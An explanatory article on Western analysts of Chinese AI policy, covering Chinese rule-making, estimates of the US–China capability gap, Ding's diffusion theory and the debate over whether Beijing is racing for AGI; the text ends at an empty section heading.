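# Western analysts of Chinese AI policy and their disagreements

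## Who studies Chinese AI policy, and from what sources

Western analysts of Chinese AI policy are a few dozen people at think tanks, universities and consultancies. They read what Chinese officials, companies and scholars publish about artificial intelligence and explain it to governments and companies abroad. Most of their evidence is public text, including plans, draft regulations, state newspapers, company filings and academic articles. They disagree about the capability gap (how far China's best models trail the best American ones, usually given in months) and about whether Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously enough for cooperation to work. They also disagree about export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Washington widened greatly in October 2022.

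### The 2017 plan

The field took shape around the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. The drafters also acknowledged that China had few original results in basic theory, lagged in high-end chips, and had too little top talent.

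DigiChina published the English text twelve days later as *Full Translation* (2017). The translators were Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Paul Triolo of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished it. American fears of losing an AI race to China also date from 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

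The translators were more guarded. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) published a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, alongside the text. In it, Creemers compared the plan to a child's list for Santa, with many wishes and few means of fulfilling them other than money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe officials whose consent the drafters needed. But he added that Beijing invests real political capital in such documents and would commit real resources to this one. Triolo and Webster thought the plan reflected the influence of a science ministry that was losing power and wanted a new mission, and they expected most of the leadership to come from private companies. Kania took the plan's ambitions more seriously. She thought China might overtake the United States, and she drew attention to military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, facilities and people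 between civilian industry and the military.

The plan did more to start Western study of Chinese AI policy than to start AI development in China. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets.

### The analysts

Chinese engineers follow American work in English, but few Americans know enough Chinese to do the reverse. The 2019 TechNode podcast episode *China Tech Talk 76* presented Jeffrey Ding's translations as an attempt to correct that imbalance, and much of the field still consists of translators.

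Webster now leads DigiChina, a project at Stanford University that translates and annotates primary documents on Chinese technology policy, especially laws and regulations on cybersecurity, data and AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs a larger translation programme for a security audience. Its translations, such as that of the 2016 Chinese government document *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, link to the Chinese original and to an archived copy, so readers can check the wording even if the original page disappears.

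Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has written the *ChinAI Newsletter* since 2018. His description of it rests on the assumption that on many questions the people who know most are Chinese people writing in Chinese. He therefore translates technology journalism, think-tank papers and essays from self-published accounts as well as official documents. In periodic round-ups such as *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, he previews ten recent articles and lets readers vote on the next translation, giving extra weight to paying subscribers. That edition included articles on the return rate of companion robots and a government think tank's safety benchmark for AI agents. The newsletter gives a good picture of what Chinese industry is discussing, though the interests of its English-speaking readers shape the selection. Ding is also known for his work on diffusion, the spread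 of a technology into ordinary use across an economy or an army.

Creemers and Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the Washington think tank New America, study China's data and digital laws. These matter for AI because much of the law that binds Chinese AI companies doesn't mention AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the statutes on personal information and network security apply to AI systems that handle such data. In 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to require state support for AI innovation as well as stronger ethical governance and security supervision.

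Triolo and Kendra Schaefer advise companies. Triolo writes mostly on chips, and Schaefer follows technology regulation at the consultancy Trivium China. Their clients need to know what a rule will mean in practice, so consultants tend to pay close attention to enforcement and to which agency is winning an argument.

Many of these people argue with one another on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, which passed 75,000 newsletter subscribers in mid-2026. ChinaTalk published a translated interview with the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in November 2024, two months before the company became famous. In April 2025 it ran a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Observers still disagree on that question, which ChinaTalk's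 *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes as hotly debated.

Several institutes cover parts of the subject. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, studies military AI and chip controls. Kania worked there on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) studies semiconductors, industrial policy and strategic competition. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Ding once led work on China, studies the country in relation to international governance and the regulation of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and how to enforce controls on it.

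### How a Chinese AI rule gets made

The fullest account of Chinese rule-making comes from Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and worked there as a reporter. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) criticized commentators abroad who dismissed Chinese rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping can ignore them, and American politicians who used the rules to promote their own agendas. He proposed to "reverse engineer" the rules. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements, then traces each one back through the bureaucracy, the scholarship and the press to its origin.

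He pictures the process as a funnel with four layers. The top layer is real-world roots. A new technology, business model or burst of public anger creates a problem, and the state of the economy limits what regulators can do about it.

Next come Xi and Communist Party ideology, which determine whether something counts as a problem and which answers are out of bounds. Sheehan thinks outsiders overrate Xi's personal part here. Xi did intervene directly in the crackdown on private tutoring and the cancelled share offering of the finance company Ant Group. On AI rules Sheehan found no such trace. State media did not credit Xi with directing them, and the texts lack the uncompromising style of his interventions. What Xi supplies is direction, as in a 2018 speech calling for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. (*Anquan*, 安全, covers both "safety" and "security", a source of much confusion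 in translation.)

In the third layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what the problem is and how to solve it. Sheehan singles out the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and scholars such as Zhang Linghan, a law professor, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Unlike Taiwan, a subject on which almost nothing is open to debate, AI has been debated fairly openly, he suggests, because the questions are technical and new, and ministries have not yet had decades to entrench their positions.

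The last layer is the party and state bureaucracies, which turn proposals into law. For AI, the leading body has been the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and censor. The CAC knows content control better than AI, so it relies on outside experts. It may consult more than a hundred of them on one regulation and ask some to draft passages. The CAC circulates a draft among its bureaus, then sends it to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries, some of which co-sign the final text. Ideas do not pass neatly from one layer to the next, and Sheehan describes their movement as "pinball".

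The rule on deepfakes is an example of the funnel. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) dates its origin to February 2019, when an internet user calling himself Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face swapped for another's. The clip went viral, and within two days he took it down and apologised. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness, citing requests from "some ministries". In August a face-swapping app called Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store and caused a second outcry. In November the CAC responded with hurried rules that banned AI-made "fake news" and required labels, but did not make clear which applications they covered.

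Ideology had little influence in this case. Sheehan finds no long doctrinal discussion of deepfakes, and officials could see the threat of fabricated images without one. The world of ideas had much more influence. Early in 2019, the CAC set up a technical committee, led by CAICT, that later collected samples of deepfake software and tested ways of detecting them. In May 2020, the research arm of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, argued in a report that the word "deepfake" was unscientific and unfair to a promising industry. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it ordered regulation of the subject in December 2020, but the CAC's draft, published in January 2022, used "deep synthesis" in its title and text.

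Tencent's success may have hurt it. Its report had advertised the many uses of AI-generated media, and the regulation covered nearly all of them, including text, whereas officials had earlier worried mostly about swapped faces. The industry and public security ministries co-signed the final version on 25 November 2022. It required providers to label generated content, prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice, and file details of their algorithms in a state registry. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the CAC soon began drafting another rule.

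Sheehan's model has predicted the form of Chinese AI regulation better than its timing. In 2023 he expected regulators to keep issuing successive narrow rules, followed by a national AI law, with a draft possible in late 2023 or 2024. Regulators have continued to issue narrow rules, including one in April 2026 from the CAC and four other agencies on chatbots that simulate human personality for sustained emotional interaction. The University of Cologne's *Love, Simulated* describes it as the first national regulation of its kind anywhere. Legal 500 reports that the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

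### When Beijing tightens and when it loosens

Scott Singer and Sheehan, colleagues at Carnegie, argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | Beijing's view of its AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
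| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules; science ministry leads |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, perhaps ahead in places | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Fines on technology companies, rules on algorithms and deep synthesis; CAC leads |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules; the economic planning agency gains influence |
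| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Back at the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Signs of both |

Their best evidence is the regulation of generative AI in 2023. The CAC's April draft required training data to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard that no developer of a large language model could meet. Scholars published objections, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much milder, and the planning agency, which is responsible for economic growth, was its second signatory after the CAC.

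The present era is harder to interpret because the two signals point in opposite directions. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can run or adapt, restored confidence in Beijing after its release in January 2025, but the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek staff had surrendered their passports, as well as new rules on labelling AI-generated content and a national push to spread AI through industry. They do not predict whether control or promotion of AI will prevail, and later events have not settled the question. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and by December ChinaTalk found their enforcement uneven at best.

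The theory is uncertain because four eras under one leader are a small sample, and the earliest fits badly. Growth was healthy then, yet the rules were light, which Singer and Sheehan attribute to a sense of being behind and to the novelty of the technology. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 also hit private tutoring and other businesses that had little to do with AI, so confidence in Chinese AI may have permitted the new rules without causing them. Still, the theory explains the reversal of 2023 better than the common assumption that Beijing always wants more control.

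### How much a published text reveals

Nearly all this work infers what leaders think from texts that other people wrote, such as scholars' articles, state newspapers and ministry statements. It is unclear how much analysts can learn about leaders' thinking from these sources.

State newspapers are arguably the most useful source. Sheehan uses how often a term appears in them as a rough proxy for the party's interest in it, and the news app Toutiao is a good example. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship paper, ran three articles in three days against Toutiao and recommendation algorithms. By December the CAC's Beijing branch had summoned Toutiao's managers. The following April the CAC had the app removed from app stores for three weeks, and regulation followed in 2021. But some articles build support for a coming decision while others justify one already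 made, and readers at the time may not be able to tell which.

Scholars' articles are weaker evidence. For example, Sheehan reports two possible origins for the algorithm registry and cannot choose between them. A legal academic, Liu Deliang, called for one in 2016, and an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Sheehan has stronger evidence for the origin of the delivery-worker protections in the 2021 regulation, because advisers who worked on the draft told him that a magazine exposé had prompted these protections. Such interviews are the best check the field has, but few analysts have the access they require.

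Reverse engineering is also biased, because it starts from existing regulations and leaves out proposals that were never adopted. Analysts can use it to trace a successful idea to a professor or a Tencent report, but not to estimate how likely the next professor's idea is to succeed, which is what a government reading a Chinese article about AI risk would want to know.

Analysts of ministry documents face the problem Creemers saw in 2017 of telling commitments from padding. They also interpret Xi's own words differently. In April 2025 he addressed a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, on AI. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, took the speech as proof that the party knows where it is behind and is mobilising to surpass the United States. Singer and Sheehan quote a warning from the same session about unprecedented risks. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk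 looked at the guest list and concluded that the experts Xi chose were more like Western scientists who worry about AI than those who do not. All three readings are compatible with what Xi said, but quoting only half of the speech favours one side.

As a rule of thumb, a text is more reliable evidence of policy the closer it is to a decision. A signed regulation is better evidence than a ministry's plan, and a scholar's essay is little evidence of the leadership's views unless something connects it to the people drafting the rules, such as the scholar's seat on a drafting group or a phrase from the essay that later appears in a regulation.

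### Interests and funding

Readers in Washington can seldom check the original Chinese themselves, so they have to trust the analysts. Critics have given several reasons to doubt the analysts' work.

Critics suspect that consultants play down the dangers and play up the costs of restrictions because their clients want to do business in or with China. Defenders usually reply that clients pay for accurate forecasts and lose money on flattering ones. Consultancies rarely publish client lists, so outsiders can do little to test either claim beyond checking the published analysis against the Chinese documents.

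A newer charge concerns analysts' ties to AI laboratories. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States must stay ahead of China because AI will soon be powerful enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations. Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, attacked the argument and asked why so few others had. He wrote that many of the people best able to criticise it, including former Biden administration officials, now work for Anthropic or hope to. Tarun Chhabra, who gave the Senate testimony, is one such official. The next month the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company had been advertising for "geopolitical analysts" and was straying outside its field. The newspaper has an obvious interest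 of its own, since it belongs to China's science ministry and was defending Chinese companies against accusations of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

One of Ding's readers replied that he had brushed aside recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human work. If that is close, Anthropic's urgency makes sense on its merits. Its hiring of China specialists is weak evidence of its motives, because a company would hire them whether it sincerely believed this or merely found the belief profitable. Ding's point about silence is harder to answer, because a field of a few dozen people loses something when a handful of them can no longer criticise their employer freely.

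In comments to Transformer, Sacks made the broadest version of the charge, asking "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" According to the article, companies have invoked a race with China to win defence contracts, oppose a Californian safety bill and seek looser copyright rules. The article also acknowledges that some people who describe a race believe in it and have legitimate concerns. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia use the rivalry to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to deny China chips, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The fact that someone profits from the idea of a race is therefore weak evidence about whether the race is real.

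Some of the funding is public. DigiChina names the Ford Foundation as its major funder, with earlier support from an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT. Ding relies on voluntary subscriptions, and paying readers get the same newsletter as everyone else. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks and since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded both CSET and the RAND Corporation, a research institute influential in the Biden administration's China policy. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this midway through its article on who paid for the race story.

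## How strong Chinese AI is

### Early estimates

Before there were chatbots to test, analysts estimated the strength of Chinese AI from inputs such as chips, researchers and money. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) made an early attempt to quantify it with an AI Potential Index, on which a country with all the world's AI capability would score 100. Ding named four drivers of AI development and looked for figures showing each country's share of the world total. He averaged the figures where he had several for one driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

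| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market; funding for makers of one kind of programmable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |

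China led only in data, which some people, including Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, thought would decide the contest. Ding tested this with the index and found that data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level, though his own equation gives a little over five times. He called the index a first attempt, and some of its inputs were unreliable. It used the number of phone users as a crude measure of useful data, and China's share of start-up funding, another input, had jumped from 11% to 48% in a single year.

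A score of half the American total was far from what many people in Washington were hearing. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be better than the United States by 2025. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarising the State Council's plan. Asked by an audience member for his own estimate, he said the two countries might be level in five years and that he could hardly see China passing the United States by then. The alarm lasted even so, and Vanian's *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) still described imminent Chinese leadership as the conventional wisdom and Ding as the dissenter.

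### The sceptics' case up to 2024

ChatGPT gave the sceptics better evidence, because they could now compare products. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the country's models were at least two or three years behind. Helen Toner works at CSET and Jenny Xiao is a venture investor.

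They also questioned some impressive announcements. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only recorded demonstrations when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones. Censorship forced developers to choose between a useful chatbot and a politically safe one. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

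The essay was an argument about American law. Technology executives were warning Congress that regulation would give China the lead, and the three compared this fear to the imaginary "missile gap" of the Cold War. The essay's description of 2023 is mostly accurate. Its weak point was the inference that laboratories dependent on foreign research would struggle to keep up. Copying a published method is usually quicker than inventing one. The three also counted the CAC's severe April draft on generative AI as a likely impediment, but the regulator softened it a month after they published.

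The sceptics should have given more weight to data on research papers. CSET found that Chinese researchers produced half as many of the world's most-cited 5% of AI papers as Americans did in 2010, and as many by 2019. At 13 leading conferences, the Chinese share rose from 13% to 31%, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. The data also gave the sceptics some support, since only 35% of the citations to those top Chinese papers came from outside China. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, a later analysis of all scientific fields, found that 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, against 10% of its other papers.

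The United States seemed to have a clearer advantage in talent. According to CSET, more than 90% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates at American universities stayed in the country. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) later tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones, though they included Yang Zhilin, founder of the AI company Moonshot.

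However, a high retention rate doesn't account for people who never came. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the authors sampled from the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. In August 2024, *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, challenged the sceptics by calling the picture of China as a mere copier false and outdated. It pointed out that staff and graduates of Tsinghua University had founded the country's four leading generative AI start-ups.

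### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's R1, published on 20 January 2025, works through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. That was hard to reconcile with a gap of two or three years between Chinese and American models.

Schmidt was among those who changed their minds. In May 2024 he had put the American lead at two or three years, but he called R1's release a turning point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the result was on trend. The cost of reaching any given level of performance had been falling steeply for years, and he judged that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He concluded that export controls mattered more than ever, while others concluded the opposite. The two reactions to R1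 can be reconciled. R1 may well have been on the cost curve Amodei described, but a gap of seven to ten months would still have surprised anyone who believed the estimates of 2023.

DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers working close to the frontier, according to a brief on Chinese open-weight models that DigiChina and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Sheehan and Zhuang noted the same month that many American start-ups were building on Qwen and on Moonshot's Kimi, often because these were cheap for their quality. This popularity is weak evidence about the capability gap, since a developer may reasonably choose the second-best model if it is much cheaper.

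### The gap in 2026

The best recent measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

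CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and gave it nine tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method also used to score school exams. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. On CAISI's scale, 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. The gap in months is the time between the model's release and the release of the American model with the same score.

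The average conceals a great deal, as these scores (in per cent) show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
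| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Nearly every model gets nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it can no longer separate them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so no developer could have trained on its questions. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as the American models on it. Z.ai had placed its model between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on coding, but CAISI found it well below an older version on PortBench. Because results vary so much between tests, a figure like the "around 3 percent" performance gap in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is nearly meaningless without the name of the test.

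Other estimates fall within a few months of CAISI's. In May CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself conceded three to six months. Analysts agree less about the trend. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) interpret CAISI's May results as showing that the gap was widening. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the lag for open models had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten at the start of 2025. CAISI and the UK institute use different tests, and a difference of a month or two is probably within the error of both.

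After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the newest American models, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made the boldest recent claim, that China "has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Those tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, so they don't fully refute Fedasiuk, though they fit the pattern in the scores of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came close on familiar public tests and fell well behind on harder ones. A gap of about six months is therefore a better estimate than parity.

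### Ding's diffusion theory

Ding thinks that people who argue about how many months China is behind are watching the wrong thing. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes a state's capacity to produce new advances from its diffusion capacity, which is its capacity to spread them through many kinds of work. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which have uses in almost every industry.

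A technology like that does little for a country while only a few leading firms use it. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little until its owners rearranged the machines and retrained the workers, and the economy as a whole gained only after thousands of other factories had done the same, which took decades. In the meantime rivals could copy the original invention, so a short head start was worth little. The country that adopted the technology most widely gained the most, and wide adoption required many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones. Ding reports in his newsletter that he found similarly slow timetables for more than ten general-purpose technologies while writing his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electrification also took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

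If the theory is right, China is weaker than its models suggest. Ding calls the problem a "diffusion deficit". His main example is cloud computing. China has strong cloud companies such as Alibaba, yet its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. He also cites slow adoption of other information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers.

Cloud use is a sensible proxy because most businesses reach AI models through the cloud, but it misses some use, since an office worker can open a chatbot even if the employer hasn't moved its own systems there. Chinese policy also pushes the other way. In American Affairs, Gregory and Hammond describe a state that regulates algorithms closely but subsidises physical infrastructure aggressively, while the United States does almost the reverse.

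### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic's *2028* paper is based on a much shorter timetable. Anthropic expects "transformative AI" by 2028 and argues that an early lead will grow, because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and because models increasingly do this research themselves. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. It also expects governments to field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years".

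The company lists domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition, and it warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. But it ranks model intelligence first, because it thinks better models drive adoption.

Ding first disputed the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but Ding says people have been telling him since 2017 that AGI is two years away. He then disputed the claim about weeks, which Anthropic had supported by discussing how quickly armies develop weapons in the war in Ukraine. Ding thinks commentators have overhyped the role of AI in drones there. Finally, he rejected the assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were about as good as America's, citing the cloud figures.

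The last of these objections is the strongest, because Anthropic's evidence that China would adopt AI faster consists largely of Beijing's plans to do so, which may not succeed. Ding's complaint about missed dates is weaker. Forecasters can get the year wrong and still be right that something is close, and models have improved enormously since 2017. Anthropic also has a good example of fast adoption that Ding's theory does not easily explain. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding answers that Firefox turned out to be fairly well protected already, and that defenders may gain as much as attackers. That may be true, but it concerns who benefits rather than how quickly, and the benefit arrived within weeks. Some uses of AI need very little reorganisation, and hacking is one that governments care about a great deal.

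### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Recursive self-improvement is the most serious objection to Ding's theory, because it could undermine both halves of it. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a six-month lag may mean a much larger gap in ability than it does today, and the rival that is behind may not have decades to copy the leader. Adoption could also speed up, because an AI agent might rewrite a company's old software, connect it to new tools and teach the staff to use them. The technologies in Ding's historical sample, such as the electric motor, could not do this, so their slow adoption may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

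Ding acknowledges the possibility but points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to switch from writing code to designing environments and feedback loops for agents. If three engineers had to adapt this much, he argues, a whole economy or army will take far longer.

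The friction in this example supports Ding's theory, but the engineers did get their product, and they reorganised their work in far less time than any factory took to electrify. Better models could also do some of the cleaning up. Ding's case is stronger for hospitals, ministries and armies, where someone has to approve a change, pay for it and take the blame if it goes wrong. Faster software does not remove those delays. His theory therefore looks more likely to hold for the economy as a whole than for software, research and hacking, the areas on which Anthropic's argument mainly depends.

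The available adoption figures count users, so they are a poor measure of how strong Chinese AI is. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, roughly 37% of the population. In a Pew Research Center survey from earlier that year, 34% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. The two figures were produced by different methods and are more than a year old, but they give no clear sign that ordinary people use AI less in China than in the United States. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also describes local adoption of language models as high, although hardware problems hold back wider deployment.

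That counts somewhat against a simple reading of the cloud figures. It doesn't refute Ding, who is concerned with whether businesses change how they work, because personal use of chatbots doesn't contribute to that. A proper test would compare Chinese and American firms of similar size and industry on how many use AI in their main business and whether it raises their productivity.

### Is China racing for AGI?

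Anthropic's paper also treats China as a competitor for the same goal. Many China specialists doubt this, at least of the government. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, has stressed Beijing's interest in applying AI to manufacturing and other industries. Similarly, in *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan told Thompson (2026) that Xi sees AI as something that will improve a huge number of industries. This is why the main policy is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Americans tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close. Sheehan thinks China's leaders have not settled on that way of seeing AI, although it is now by far the technology they care about most.

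Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal, and other companies have discussed self-improvement on calls with investors. Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to the hard problems of safety and security. His view is supported by a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. Thompson also cites a post by Chan himself on the growing number of Chinese papers about "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

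Liang was speaking to investors, and talk of AGI can attract money, so some scepticism is reasonable. But his private remarks match DeepSeek's stated goal, and it would be odd to dismiss both. "AGI" may also mean different things in China and America. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab wrote in ChinaTalk that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden acceleration in software. She suggests that each country favours the route that suits what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in America.

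Sheehan and Chorzempa are mostly describing different people. Chinese laboratories can pursue AGI even if their government mainly wants better factories, much as American laboratories began pursuing it before Washington paid attention. It now looks fairly clear that the Chinese laboratories want AGI, but it is unclear whether Beijing does. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so a decision to concentrate them in one or two laboratories, leaving the others short, would be good evidence that the leadership had joined the race.

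## Whether Beijing takes AI safety seriously, and whether cooperation can work

A government that expected AGI soon would have reason to both want and fear it. Western analysts disagree about whether China's leaders fear it, partly because Chinese officials discuss the subject using the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security."

### The trouble with *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security." An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean preventing a model from escaping its operators' control, protecting it from hackers, stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen, or reducing the industry's dependence on American chips. Translating the word as "safety" can make a censorship rule sound like a precaution against catastrophe. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever the context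 leaves the meaning open.

Context sometimes helps clarify what Chinese officials mean by AI safety. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan noted that the clause appeared in a section on national security, after food, drugs and biosafety, while AI-generated content came up in a different section. He concluded that the party was referring to large-scale dangers to the public, comparable to epidemics or industrial disasters, and not to censorship.

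However, the clause directly follows one on cybersecurity, so it may refer to hacking. Official commentary did not settle what it meant. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models, which is much closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety.

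### Evidence of growing concern

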